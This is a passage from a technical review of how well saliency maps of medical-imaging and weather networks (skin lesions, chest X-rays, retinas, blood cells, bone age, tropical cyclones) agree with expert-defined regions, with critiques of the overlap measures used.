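| All patterns together | 0.5 | 0.132 | 0.3 | 0.136 |

These numbers are low. The best network in a 2018 competition, trained specifically to outline the patterns, reached 0.307. Nunnari and colleagues emphasize that their maps reached 0.143, almost half of that, without any training on outlines. But 0.143 is the VGG-16 average for harmless moles that the network misclassified, and the moles it got right averaged 0.134. For melanomas, the average was higher when the diagnosis was correct (0.135) than when it was wrong (0.086). For ResNet-50, neither difference was statistically significant. Nunnari and colleagues suggest that a map far from the expected patterns could warn a doctor of a missed melanoma. That might work for VGG-16 and melanomas, but on this evidence I wouldn't call overlap a general sign of a correct answer.

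The skin study also lacks a chance level. A map that covers the whole image scores exactly the share of the image that the patterns occupy, but Nunnari and colleagues don't report the average share. Without it, readers can't tell how far the mean score of 0.132 is above that of an uninformative map.

### Chest X-rays and the human benchmark

A low score is also hard to judge without knowing how well a second expert would have done. A test on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, made this comparison for ten findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings in a test set of 668 images. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and the researchers scored both their outlines and the saliency maps against the first two radiologists' outlines. For the hit rate, the three radiologists also marked the single most representative point of each finding.

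The researchers tried seven methods: Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, masking, and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% below.

The maps fell furthest short of the radiologists on lung lesions, with an IoU 76% lower and a hit rate 66% lower. They also did badly on support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355. Yet the network detected these devices very well, ranking an image with a device above one without about 97% of the time.

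In general, the maps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. The researchers suspect this is because Grad-CAM is coarse. Its 14×14 grid had to be stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels across. That is far wider than a thin tube, so a network could rely entirely on the tube and its map would still get a poor IoU.

But the network could also be relying on something else, such as the kind of patient who tends to have a tube. The researchers point out that a low score could mean that the network is bad, the saliency method is bad, or both. Their data can't separate these cases.

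Saliency maps can score higher than radiologists when both are compared with the reference outlines. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the maps' IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. Their IoU was also higher for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but their hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding. The maps' IoU may be higher because radiologists draw the edges of these hazy areas differently from one another, so a large smooth blob overlaps with the reference outline better than a careful drawing does.

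The researchers scored only true positives, so that missed diagnoses wouldn't count against the saliency method. They also averaged the maps of several trained networks, which gave a higher IoU than maps from a single network for all ten findings.

### Retinas: when the outline leaves something out

Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) found in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* that overlap with an expert's outline does not always match importance to the network. They trained networks to detect two eye diseases. They used photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina's blood vessels, and cross-sectional scans for active neovascular macular degeneration, in which fluid collects in or under the retina. They compared 14 saliency methods with expert outlines on 81 photographs and 52 scans.

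Their measure was the Dice loss, which is one minus a version of the Dice coefficient that accepts graded maps:

$$D=1-\frac{2\sum_i R_iS_i}{\sum_i R_i^2+\sum_i S_i^2}$$

Here $R_i$ is the map's score at pixel $i$, and $S_i$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. This avoids a hard threshold, but the result still depends on a choice about how much of the map counts as salient. The raw maps were so sparse that Ayhan and colleagues added a processing step to enlarge the salient areas. They tried 20 settings for each combination of disease, network and method, and kept the one that fitted the experts' outlines best. The reported scores are therefore the best of those 20 settings, and would probably be lower on new images with the same settings.

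For diabetic retinopathy, the saliency maps that overlapped best with the experts' outlines came from guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradients over noisy copies of the image. Ayhan and colleagues then ran a perturbation test. They divided each image into squares and replaced the squares with noise, starting with the most salient. They compared how quickly the network's output for "diseased" fell with how quickly it fell when the squares were replaced in random order. They repeated the test with the experts' outlines in place of a saliency map.

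The experts' outlines did about as well as many of the saliency methods, so the marked lesions clearly mattered to the networks. SmoothGrad was one of the two best methods on overlap with the experts' markings, but it ranked near the bottom by effect on the network, significantly below the outlines. Its maps often highlighted blood vessels and captured fewer lesions than those of guided backpropagation.

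The scans gave a different result. At first, removing squares in the order given by the outlines lowered the output as fast as following the saliency maps. Once the marked fluid was gone, the outlines did no better than a random order, while the saliency maps still identified squares that affected the output. Part of this difference was unavoidable, because an outline doesn't rank the squares outside it. But the maps' continued success means that the networks also used areas outside the outlines.

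Ayhan and colleagues identify one such area as the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, which the experts never marked. Fluid can change the shape of the fovea, so the networks may have picked up a real sign of disease. A faithful map would then score lower for showing it. Ayhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they largely neglected differences between experts, so the study has no human benchmark like the one for chest X-rays.

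### Looser ways to measure agreement

Some researchers avoid IoU because it gives coarse maps low scores. In *MultiTask learning AI system to assist BCC diagnosis with dual explanation*, Matas, Serrano and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. A dermatologist outlined the relevant patterns in 334 images. The researchers rejected Dice and Jaccard (IoU) scores because Grad-CAM highlights larger areas than the precise outlines, and instead compared the distributions of Grad-CAM values inside and outside the outlines.

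For correctly classified images, mean saliency was 0.57 inside the dermatologist's outlines and 0.16 outside. For misclassified images, it was 0.33 and 0.14. Comparing means requires no threshold, and the gap is large, but precision can still be low if the outlines cover a small part of the image. If they cover 20% of a correctly classified image, the inside contributes 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.114 to the total and the outside contributes 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128, so more than half of the saliency would lie outside the outlines.

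The background also includes ordinary skin around the lesion, so a map that highlighted the whole lesion evenly could produce a similar gap. Comparing the outlined patterns with the rest of the lesion would be a harder and more informative test.

In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in blood diseases estimated the overlap by eye. Each looked at Grad-CAM maps for 50 cells and compared them with a mental picture of the regions they would use for a diagnosis. They put 74.7% of the maps above an IoU of 0.7 and 1.3% below 0.3.

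These estimates are surprisingly high. When radiologists actually drew their outlines in the chest X-ray test, their best average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. White blood cells have clearer edges than most findings in a lung, which may explain some of the difference. IoU is also hard to judge by eye. Two regions of equal size that share 80% of their area look like an excellent match, but their IoU is only 0.67. The specialists could also see the heatmap while they imagined their own regions, which may have made the two more similar. No two specialists rated the same cell, so we can't check whether they would have agreed.

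Mehmood and colleagues also measured where the saliency fell, and on average 95.1% of it was inside the cell. The images are close crops of single cells, though, so the share expected by chance could be high, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the cell fills. A more useful test compared the Grad-CAM values with a specialist's markings of diagnostic features on 100 images. The correlation averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.38 for the cytoplasm volume of neutrophils to 0.89 for the granules of eosinophils. Mehmood and colleagues note that such agreement shows plausibility, not faithfulness.

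Grades given by eye can also agree by chance. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) asked two dermatologists to grade 100 melanomas from 0 to 2 for asymmetry and for irregular borders, then to grade the saliency maps on similar scales. They counted equal grades as total agreement and grades one step apart as partial agreement. For borders, Grad-CAM reached total agreement in 33% of cases and at least partial agreement in 91%. Two people each picking one of the three grades at random would reach 33% and 78%.

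Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues doubt some of their higher scores. LIME had the most total agreement on asymmetry, but its patchwork maps are almost never symmetric, and melanomas are usually asymmetric too. Eigen-CAM often drew a large rectangle over the lesion, which included the border in most cases. Both methods can therefore score well on these features even if their maps reflect nothing the network learned about them.

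### What an agreement score has to come with

Suppose a paper reports an IoU of 0.25 between a network's saliency maps and the wrist bones, which cover 20% of the image. If the thresholded map covers 10% of the image, the IoU expected by chance is about 0.07 and the maximum is 0.5, so 0.25 is a fair result. If a lower threshold makes the map cover 60%, the chance level is about 0.18 and the maximum is 0.33, so 0.25 is a much smaller gain over chance. The reader therefore needs to know the threshold rule, whether the researchers chose it on the images they scored, and the chance level for maps of that size.

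We can't judge from either of these whether 0.25 is good enough, so the minimum report also includes agreement between experts, measured on the same images with the same score. If two radiologists who outline the same bones reach 0.9 with each other, the map is a poor substitute for a radiologist's outline. If they reach only 0.3, the map is nearly as close to one radiologist's outline as another radiologist's outline would be.

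For a measure without a threshold, such as hit rate or saliency share, any smoothing or rescaling of the map replaces the first item, and the other two stay the same.

### Moving the measures to regression

The formulas for IoU and hit rate, the chance calculations and the comparison between experts all carry over unchanged. However, the input map can now have negative scores as well as positive ones.

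Saliency share can exceed 100% when some regions raise the prediction and others lower it. If a prediction is 20 months above the reference value, with the wrist contributing +26 months and the fingers −6, the wrist's share of the total is 26/20, or 130%. Using absolute values gives 26/32, or 81%, but loses the direction of the contributions. It is safer to report positive and negative scores separately. This also applies to IoU and hit rate, because the strongest positive and negative points may lie in different bones.

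Regression predictions also can't be divided into correct and incorrect ones for comparison. A bone age estimate can be off by two months or by twenty, so one would instead check whether agreement falls as the error grows. In the chest X-ray test, more confident predictions tended to have better overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings. Part of that correlation came from the method, because the researchers blanked the map whenever the probability fell below a cut-off. A regression network usually outputs only an estimate, with no measure of confidence to compare with overlap.

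The chance level needs to be set more carefully when every image has the same layout. A lung lesion can be almost anywhere in the lungs, so a map that highlights it must depend on that particular X-ray. Hand X-rays usually show the same bones in roughly the same places, so a fixed blob over the wrist would overlap well with the wrist bones of nearly every child. To test for this, one can score each map against the bone outlines from a different child's X-ray. If the agreement hardly changes, the score mostly reflects the standard position of the hand.

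Finally, none of these measures solves the problem that a map of locations can't show the state of a graded feature. In the blood cell study, for example, the specialist marked the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm as a region, but a ratio has no location of its own. A map can cover the nucleus and the cytoplasm perfectly whether or not the network compares their sizes.

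## Bone age: network sensitivity and the regions radiologists score

Doctors use an X-ray of the left hand and wrist to estimate how far a child's skeleton has developed, and express the result as an age. A large gap between this bone age and the child's real age can point to a growth or hormone disorder. Radiologists had written feature-based rules for the estimate decades before anyone trained an image regression network to make it.

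### An atlas and a scoring system

The Greulich-Pyle atlas of 1950 is the most common manual method, according to *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method*. Greulich and Pyle studied X-rays of about 1,000 white children from middle- and upper-class families in Cleveland, Ohio. The atlas has 31 standard images for boys and 27 for girls, according to *Evaluation of Bone Age in Children*. A radiologist starts near the child's real age, finds the most similar standard, and then goes through the bones one by one. The result is a single age for the whole hand, and the atlas has no formula for weighting the bones.

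The second version of the Tanner-Whitehouse method, TW2, uses twenty bones. *Skeletal age assessed by TW2 using 20-bone, carpal and RUS score systems* lists them as seven carpals (the small bones of the wrist) and thirteen long bones. The long bones are the radius and ulna of the forearm and the bones of the thumb, middle finger and little finger. The radiologist gives each bone a stage from A to H or I. For a long bone, the stage depends on the size and shape of the epiphysis (the growing end) and on how far the growth plate has fused. Each stage has a set score, and the total converts to a bone age, as *Factors affecting prepubertal and pubertal bone age progression* explains.

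These scores make Tanner-Whitehouse easier than the atlas to compare with a saliency map. One can outline each bone, add up the saliency inside the outline, and compare the total with the bone's points. Radiologists using the atlas match the whole hand, so saliency on almost any bone would count as agreement. Some networks copy the scoring method and grade each bone, such as the one in *Automated Bone Age Assessment* (Xu, Xu and Li, 2022), but most of the networks below predict age directly from the image.

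The bones a network relies on can affect its age estimate. *Discordance among skeletal maturity indicators* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 comparison in which the carpals looked 4 to 25 months younger than the whole hand on 77 of 100 X-rays. A network that relied on the carpals but was trained on whole-hand ages could learn to correct for the average lag, but not for its variation between children.

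The network's accuracy doesn't show which bones it uses, because the bones carry much of the same information. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* describes BoneXpert, a program that estimates the age of the whole hand separately from each of 21 tubular bones. Hormones control the growth of all these bones in the same way, so BoneXpert needs only eight of them to give a result.

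### Changing one pixel at a time

Wang (2021), in *Probing an AI regression model for hand bone age determination*, measured how sensitive a network's predicted age was to each pixel. The network used InceptionV3, a well-known image classifier, to extract 2,048 features from an X-ray, and three more layers to predict an age from them. Wang trained it on 6,021 X-rays of boys' hands from a public competition, after blacking out everything outside the hand. On 100 test images, with bone ages from 15 months to 18 years, the network was off by 0.68 years on average, about as accurate as a typical radiologist.

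To draw a map, Wang raised the brightness of one pixel by one unit on a scale from 0 to 254, ran the network again and recorded the change in predicted age. This change approximates the partial derivative of the predicted age with respect to that pixel. Doing this for every pixel in the hand took about 13 minutes per image, but the method required no access to the network's weights.

Wang then averaged the absolute values over five regions: the wrist, the middle section of the metacarpals (the long bones of the palm), the joints between the metacarpals and the fingers, the fingers, and a patch of muscle between the first two metacarpals. To compare children of different ages, Wang divided each region's mean by the sum of the means for the four regions that contain bone.

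By this measure, the wrist mattered most in the youngest boys and less in older ones, while the middle of the metacarpals was the least sensitive region overall. The trend with age was statistically significant in three of the four bone regions. These three trends aren't independent, because the four values always add up to one. When the wrist's value falls, at least one of the others has to rise.

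The wrist and metacarpal results fit what radiologists know. A baby of a few months has only a few visible carpals, and most carpals have stabilised by about age eight. The middle of a metacarpal is fairly mature very early and has little effect on a Tanner-Whitehouse stage, which depends on the growing end of the bone.

Neither scheme uses muscle, yet the network was more sensitive to it than to any bone region. Mean sensitivity was 0.0092 months per unit of brightness for muscle and 0.0061 for the wrist, the highest of the bone regions.

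### Sensitivity without contribution

Wang's measurements outside the hand help to explain this. In five cases, Wang also changed pixels in the black background, which had been zero in every training image. These pixels can't explain why one boy's predicted age is higher than another's, since they are identical in both images. Yet changing one of them by one unit moved the prediction by 0.034 months on average, more than five times as much as changing a pixel in the wrist.

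The background had the highest sensitivity in the image but contributed nothing to the difference between any two hands. Wang's explanation is that the network had only received zeros there, and training doesn't set the weights for such pixels to zero. The network therefore responds unpredictably when the background changes.

Wang suggests that the muscle is a similar weak point, where noise or an unexpected object could cause an error. This is plausible but untested. A boy's hand muscles also grow, so the network may have learned something from them that no bone atlas mentions. Covering the muscle in the test images and measuring the change in error would begin to test this.

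Taking absolute values is also a problem because the derivatives switched rapidly between positive and negative from one pixel to the next. If one pixel has a derivative of +0.006 and its neighbour −0.006, their mean absolute value is 0.006, but brightening both equally barely changes the predicted age. A growing bone changes many neighbouring pixels together. The mean absolute derivative doesn't measure how the network would respond to that, or how many months the wrist added to the prediction.

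### Means and totals

The ranking of the regions also depends on whether one averages or adds. For a region $r$ with $N_r$ pixels, the mean and the total are

$$m_r=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i\in r}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|,\qquad T_r=N_r\,m_r$$

Suppose one region covers 40% of the hand with a mean of 1, and another covers 10% with a mean of 3. The small region ranks higher by mean, but the large one ranks higher by total, with 0.4 against 0.3.

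Wang reports the average area and mean of each region, so we can estimate the totals by multiplying them:

| Region | Share of the five regions' area | Mean (months per unit of brightness) | Approximate share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 26% | 0.0061 | 30% |
| Middle of the metacarpals | 12% | 0.0039 | 9% |
| Metacarpal-finger joints | 23% | 0.0054 | 24% |
| Fingers | 36% | 0.0043 | 30% |
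| Muscle | 4% | 0.0092 | 6% |

The muscle ranks first by mean sensitivity but last by total sensitivity. The fingers rank fourth by mean but tie with the wrist by total.

A region's mean sensitivity is the better choice for finding where a small disturbance would most affect the prediction. Total sensitivity is closer to a Tanner-Whitehouse score, since both add up over the hand, but it also depends on a region's area, and here the totals mostly follow the areas. Wang concludes that the network takes a holistic approach and uses all the bone regions. That may be right, but these totals are weak evidence for it, because a map of pure noise would also give totals roughly proportional to area.

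### Six regions of a mouse's leg

Asgharzadeh, Röhrle and colleagues (2019), in *Decoding the Rejuvenating Effects of Mechanical Loading on Skeletal Maturation*, used totals instead of means. They scanned the legs of 20 adult mice four times, at five-day intervals, and trained a network on flattened images of the right tibia and fibula. The network classifies each image as day 0, 5, 10 or 15, but one could calculate regional shares the same way for a regression network.

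They took the absolute gradient of the training loss with respect to each pixel and divided each bone into three slices of equal height. A slice's share is its summed saliency divided by the sum for both bones. The average shares were:

| Slice | Day 0 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tibia | 24% | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| Middle tibia | 21% | 23% | 24% | 26% |
| Lower tibia | 42% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
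| Upper fibula | 5% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Middle fibula | 4% | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Lower fibula | 3% | 17% | 15% | 11% |

The tibia received at least 68% of the saliency at every age, and Asgharzadeh and colleagues suggest that it holds more of the information about age. But the tibia also made up about 76% of the bone volume they measured, so much of its share may come from its size. They don't report how much of the flattened image each slice covered, which is needed to calculate the means.

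Size can't easily explain the drop in the lower tibia's share from 42% to 23%, because the tibia's volume hardly changed over the 15 days. This makes the trend more interesting than the individual shares. The trend is still hard to interpret because the map for a day-0 bone explains the loss for the answer "day 0", while the map for a day-15 bone explains the loss for "day 15". A regression network avoids this complication because it has a single output for all ages. Most of the maps also came from mice used to train the network, with only 8 of the 79 images coming from animals not used in training.

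Asgharzadeh and colleagues relate the lower tibia's high share to the loss of spongy bone there, and the upper tibia's share to growth near the growth plate. They offered these explanations after seeing the maps, and I think they could have explained quite different shares just as well.

Another part of the study comes closer to testing a prediction. The researchers repeatedly compressed each mouse's left leg, which strengthens bone. After 15 days, the network classified 74% of these legs as younger than they were. If the compressed bones had come to resemble younger ones, their saliency should be distributed like that of untreated bones of the predicted age. In the tibia, eight of nine comparisons showed no significant difference.

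Some of the groups were tiny. The network predicted "day 5" for only about two bones, and the lower tibia's share in these was 52%, compared with 33% in real day-5 bones. With so few bones, even this gap of 19 percentage points was not statistically significant. In the fibula, four of the nine comparisons showed significant differences.

### Regions that shift with age

In *Fully Automated Deep Learning System for Bone Age Assessment*, Lee, Tajmir and colleagues (2017) compared saliency maps of hand X-rays with what an atlas describes at different stages of growth. Their network was a classifier with one class for each year of age from 5 to 18. They made the maps by masking small patches of each X-ray.

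Before puberty, the maps highlighted the carpals and the middle and end bones of the fingers. During puberty, the carpals became less important than the fingers. After puberty, the wrist became important again. This return is the most convincing detail because the carpals have long since matured, and only the growth plates of the radius and ulna, which are the last to close, are still changing at the wrist.

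Lee and colleagues describe the match with the atlas as partial. They show six maps for each stage, picked to represent the general trend, and give no regional scores. They also warn that the network could be using unknown features that happen to lie in the same places as the radiologists' features.

*Deeplasia*, a later bone age study, uses a weaker check. It presents ten maps and reports that they mainly highlight the finger and palm joints and the carpals, the regions relevant to bone age. All ten children are girls aged 7 to 11, so the maps can't show whether the important regions change as children grow up.

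*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Aging Clock Models* (Kalyakulina, Yusipov and colleagues, 2023) reviews similar shifts in networks that estimate age from teeth, chest X-rays and faces. In one face study, the forehead and the space between the eyes mattered most for young people, and the chin and neck for old people. Without a scheme that specifies in advance which regions should matter at which age, almost any shift can be made to sound reasonable.

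Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attention-Guided Discriminative Region Localization and Label Distribution Learning for Bone Age Assessment*, found less sign of a shift. They trained a classifier with one class for each month up to 240, and its maps highlighted the carpals in example hands of different ages. When they erased the carpals and retrained, the maps highlighted the joints of the metacarpals instead. They conclude that the carpals and these joints are the two most important regions for bone age. That is odd for older children, since Lee and colleagues note that the carpals are typically mature by about 5 to 7 years.

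Chen and colleagues also trained regression networks on cropped regions. The average error was 6.1 months with the carpal region, 7.0 with the metacarpal region and 7.3 with the whole image. The crops probably did better than the whole image because they kept more detail. The carpal crops may also have included the nearby ends of the radius and ulna, which would explain how they worked for teenagers. The two regions gave similar accuracy, so a network could rely mostly on one of them. *Chronological age estimation of lateral cephalometric radiographs with deep learning* (2021) reports the same redundancy in side-view X-rays of the skull, where a single region predicted age about as well as the whole image.

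### Labels in the background

The regions a map highlights can also fall entirely outside the hand. *Residual Attention based Network for Hand Bone Age Assessment* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2019) presents a regression network with internal attention modules, which calculate a score for each location and use it to strengthen or weaken the features there. These scores can be drawn as maps, but unlike the post-hoc maps discussed so far, they are part of the network's own calculation.

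When Wu and colleagues ran the finished network without first cutting out the hand, all the modules gave high attention to the labels on the X-ray film. The average error on images with labels was 12 months. With the hand cut out, the error was 7.38 months and the attention fell on the bones. The two errors aren't fully comparable, because the 12 months applies only to images with labels and Wu and colleagues had designed the network for hands that were already cut out. Still, the difference suggests that the odd-looking maps showed a real problem rather than noise.

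Cutting out the hand removes the labels, but Wang's results show that a network can still be sensitive to the background. If the cutting step leaves part of a label behind, a network trained only on black backgrounds may respond badly.

Wu and colleagues cite earlier work for the importance of carpals in young children and don't compare age groups themselves, so their study is evidence about background labels and not about which bones matter at different ages. Kalyakulina and colleagues nevertheless credit them with finding that carpals matter for infants and toddlers and other hand bones for older children.

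### Predicting the shift in advance

The Tanner-Whitehouse scores would allow a much stricter test of the shift than any of these studies carried out. Let $s_r(t)$ be the average number of points that the bones in region $r$ have at age $t$. The region's share of the points gained over the next year is

$$p_r(t)=\frac{s_r(t+1)-s_r(t)}{\sum_q\left(s_q(t+1)-s_q(t)\right)}$$

where the sum runs over all regions. Suppose the carpals gain 30 of the hand's 50 new points in one early year, and 5 of 50 in a later one. Their predicted share falls from 60% to 10%, and one can check whether their share of the saliency falls in a similar way.

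Checking whether the wrist's share of saliency falls with age would rule out some maps that do well on ordinary overlap scores. A fixed blob over the wrist would fail because its share can't change. For a map that only follows bone edges, the wrist's share should rise in early childhood, as more carpals become visible and add edges. Wang's finding that the wrist becomes less important with age is therefore better evidence than a high wrist score at any one age.

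Wang's wrist region combines the carpals with the ends of the radius and ulna, so its importance should fall as the carpals mature and rise again towards the end of growth, as in the maps of Lee and colleagues. Wang fitted a straight line, which can't show a fall followed by a rise, so the result is still only part of the predicted pattern. Separate regions for the carpals and the forearm bones would make both changes visible.

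The test also needs a control region. Wang's fitted line for sensitivity in the muscle, relative to the sum of the bone regions, rises from about 0.41 at 15 months to 0.50 at 18 years. Wang doesn't say whether this slope is statistically significant, but if sensitivity can change this much in a region without bone, a modest trend in a bone region isn't enough to confirm the scheme.

Sensitivity is also the wrong quantity to compare with points gained. A closer match would be a conserved attribution that uses the hands of children a year younger as reference inputs. Its scores would give the number of months each region contributes to the difference in predicted age, which is roughly what $p_r(t)$ describes.

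Even then, a failed prediction would be harder to interpret than a successful one. The scheme identifies the bones that change most at each age, but a network doesn't have to use them if other bones provide enough of the same information. A network that estimated a toddler's age from the fingers without using the carpals would fail the test but might still be accurate.

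## Tropical cyclones: Grad-CAM and the cloud patterns of the Dvorak technique

Tropical cyclones are mostly over open ocean, where few instruments can measure the wind, so forecasters use satellite images to estimate a storm's intensity (its highest sustained wind speed near the surface). For decades they have followed a written procedure called the Dvorak technique. Some researchers have compared the cloud patterns it describes with the saliency maps of networks that predict wind speed.

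### The Dvorak technique

Vernon Dvorak developed the technique between 1969 and 1984. A forecaster first decides which cloud pattern an image shows. In a curved band, the clouds spiral part of the way around the storm's centre. In a central dense overcast, a shield of thunderstorm cloud covers the centre. Stronger storms usually have an eye, a warm hole in the middle of the cold cloud. In a shear pattern, winds have pushed the cloud to one side of the centre.

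The forecaster then measures the pattern, for example how far the band curls, how large the overcast is, or how much warmer the eye is than the cloud tops around it. The result is a T-number from 1 to 8, which a table converts to a wind speed:

| Pattern | T-numbers | Wind speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Curved band | 1.0 to 4.5 | 25 to 77 |
| Shear | 1.5 to 3.5 | 25 to 55 |
| Central dense overcast | 2.5 to 5.0 | 35 to 90 |
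| Eye | 4.5 to 8.0 | 77 to 170 |

Two storms with an eye in the same place can therefore differ in wind speed by 93 knots (about 170 km/h). A map that highlights the eye would fit both estimates equally well.

Some of the rules use information that isn't in the image, such as a limit on how quickly the estimate may change. *Deep Learning-based Tropical Cyclone Intensity Estimation Portal* (Freitag, Maskey and colleagues, 2019) quotes an official discussion of Tropical Storm Otis, whose clouds supported an estimate of only about 45 knots while the rules kept the Dvorak estimates higher.

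Forecasters also disagree with each other. *Estimating Tropical Cyclone Intensity by Satellite Imagery Utilizing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites Tropical Storm Ophelia in October 2017, which one group of experts put at 45 knots and another at 65. An automated version of the Dvorak technique gave 33 knots. According to *Benchmarking Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification with Satellite Images and Attention-based Deep Models* (2019), the automated version scores an image against each cloud pattern, for instance by testing how well the cloud bands fit a spiral. It then calculates the intensity with a method specific to the best match.

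### Networks that learn from Dvorak estimates

The networks below learn to predict wind speed directly, without being given the patterns. Freitag and colleagues' network has four convolutional layers, each with a pooling layer that merges neighbouring cells, then four fully connected layers and a linear output. They collected 103,600 infrared images, in which each pixel records a temperature, usually that of the cloud tops. *Deepti* (Maskey, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) reports a root mean squared error of 13.24 knots for the system that came out of this project.

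Chen and colleagues added satellite estimates of rainfall and reached an error of 8.39 knots on 94 storms from 2017. They left out the pooling layers because merging cells blurs small details such as the sharp edge of an eye. Strong storms remain the hardest to estimate. *Uncertainty Aware Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Estimation from Satellite Data* (Lehmann, Gottschling and colleagues, 2024) compared a range of methods, and the best had errors of roughly 9 to 11 knots overall but did substantially worse on the higher hurricane categories.

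The wind speeds used for training aren't independent of the expert scheme, because a large majority of them come from forecasters' Dvorak analyses, as Chen and colleagues point out. A network that reproduces these wind speeds is partly imitating people who looked at the eye, so it would not be surprising if it used the eye too. This gives us a reason to believe the claim before drawing any map, as the definition of disorder did in the silica glass study.

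The reason is weaker here because a network could match the forecasters' numbers through something that varies with them, such as the area of cold cloud. Low error against these labels also partly measures agreement with the Dvorak technique rather than with the actual wind. Chen and colleagues checked this on 482 cases with aircraft observations and found an error of 8.79 knots, so their network doesn't seem to have learned only the forecasters' habits.

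### What researchers report from the maps

In their slides, Freitag and colleagues show activation maps for each hurricane category, labeled with the number of images, from 105 in category 1 down to 4 in category 5. The labels suggest that each map is an average. A poster also titled *Deepti*, by Maskey, Ramachandran and colleagues, shows two more maps, for Hurricane Florence, under a heading about how the system makes decisions. Neither the slides nor the poster gives an overlap score.

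If the category maps are averages, they overemphasise the centre. Spiral bands lie at different angles in different storms, so averaging would blur highlights on them into a faint ring, while highlights on the eye would all fall in the same place. A network that relied heavily on the bands in every storm could still produce an average map with a bright centre.

In *Global versus Local*, Dwivedi (2024) makes the most explicit comparison with Dvorak's patterns. He trained ten copies of AlexNet, an early image network, on different random samples of storms from a public competition and averaged their predictions. The error was 9.03 knots, compared with 13.62 for Deepti, the competition's benchmark model. He then took the median of the ten Grad-CAM maps. In one example, the median map has the comma shape of one of Dvorak's drawings, and in a set of storms with high wind speeds, the maps peak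 near the eye. Dwivedi concludes that the cloud structure near the centre becomes more important as wind speed rises.

He judged all of this visually, without outlining the eye or the bands. He also doesn't show a comparable set of weak storms, which he would need to support the claim that the centre becomes more important as wind speed rises. If the maps include Grad-CAM's usual ReLU, which removes negative contributions, the trend could even be an artefact. A weak storm's missing eye is evidence for a lower wind speed, so the ReLU would remove it from the map, and a network that relied on the centre equally in all storms would seem to use it only in strong ones.

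The ten separate maps also differ a lot. Dwivedi welcomes this because averaging identical networks would gain nothing. But the median at each pixel is the average of the fifth and sixth ranked values. If four networks relied strongly on an outer band and six did not use it, the band would vanish from the median map, even though those four networks contribute 40% of the weight in the prediction.

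*Structural Forecasting for Short-term Tropical Cyclone Intensity Guidance* (McNeely, Khokhlov and colleagues, 2022) predicts wind speed 6 and 12 hours ahead. It reduces each infrared image to four radial profiles, one for each quarter of the compass, which give the average temperature at each distance from the storm's centre. The network takes 24 hours of these profiles, including simulated future ones, along with earlier wind speed estimates. The paper explains the forecasts using SHAP, which estimates the Shapley values described earlier.

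From SHAP maps of three hurricanes (Dorian, Jose and Nicole), they conclude that the presence or absence of an eye is generally the key feature, and that temperatures in the core outside the eye also matter. This conclusion again describes the maps without measuring them. It is still more useful than a bright spot on the eye, because SHAP values are signed. An eye should raise the forecast and its absence should lower it, so one could count how often the signs follow this rule.

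However, the radial profile partly determines this result. Averaging over a quadrant removes the shape of a band that spirals around the storm, so the map can't match Dvorak's curved band pattern. The profile also enlarges the eye. The profile covers 400 km in steps of 5 km, so an eye with a radius of 20 km fills 4 of the 80 steps, or 5%. In the original image, the same eye covers (20/400)², or 0.25%, of the circle with a 400 km radius. If saliency were distributed at random, the eye would therefore get 20 times as much of it in the profile as in the image.

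*D-MINT*, a tutorial for another network that estimates wind speed, also shows SHAP values for infrared images. For a 105-knot storm, the strongest signal comes from the eye in an image taken 12 hours earlier. The network takes five very similar images, so this signal may reflect the strength of the eye in all of them. *D-MINT* warns against concluding that the network relies more on older images.

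Cucuzzella, Wood and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Multi-Resolution Analysis of the Convective Structure of Tropical Cyclones*. They trained a classifier, not a regression network, to decide whether a sequence of images leads up to rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. In their example, Hurricane Eta, the network trained on raw infrared images focused on the edges of the image. They trained another network on wavelet coefficients, which record how strongly the temperature changes at several scales, and its maps highlighted the storm's curvature and cloud cover.

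Cucuzzella and colleagues interpret the highlighted edges in the first network's map as a sign that it struggled to find the storm's structure. They may be right, since it classified worse than the wavelet network. But this is only one map of one storm, and the highlighted edges could be as harmless as the strip along the top of the leaf-counting maps. The researchers also limited which regions the wavelet maps could highlight. At the finest scale, they kept only coefficients from the inner quarter of the radius because they expected the area in and near the eye to matter most.

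The Dvorak rules for current wind speed also don't predict rapid intensification, so the edge map doesn't contradict the regression studies. It shows only that a network trained on storm images can produce a saliency map that is dark in the middle.

### Is the storm always in the middle?

A map that peaks in the middle of every picture will agree with the eye if every picture has the storm in the middle. The studies don't all say how they placed their storms, but most contain some evidence:

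| Study | Network's output | Evidence that storms are centred |
|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | Wind speed | They plan an "improved centering algorithm" |
| Dwivedi | Wind speed | The paper doesn't say |
| McNeely and colleagues | Wind speed in 6 and 12 hours | The paper says so, and the profiles require it |
| Cucuzzella and colleagues | Rapid intensification, yes or no | They select coefficients by distance from the centre |

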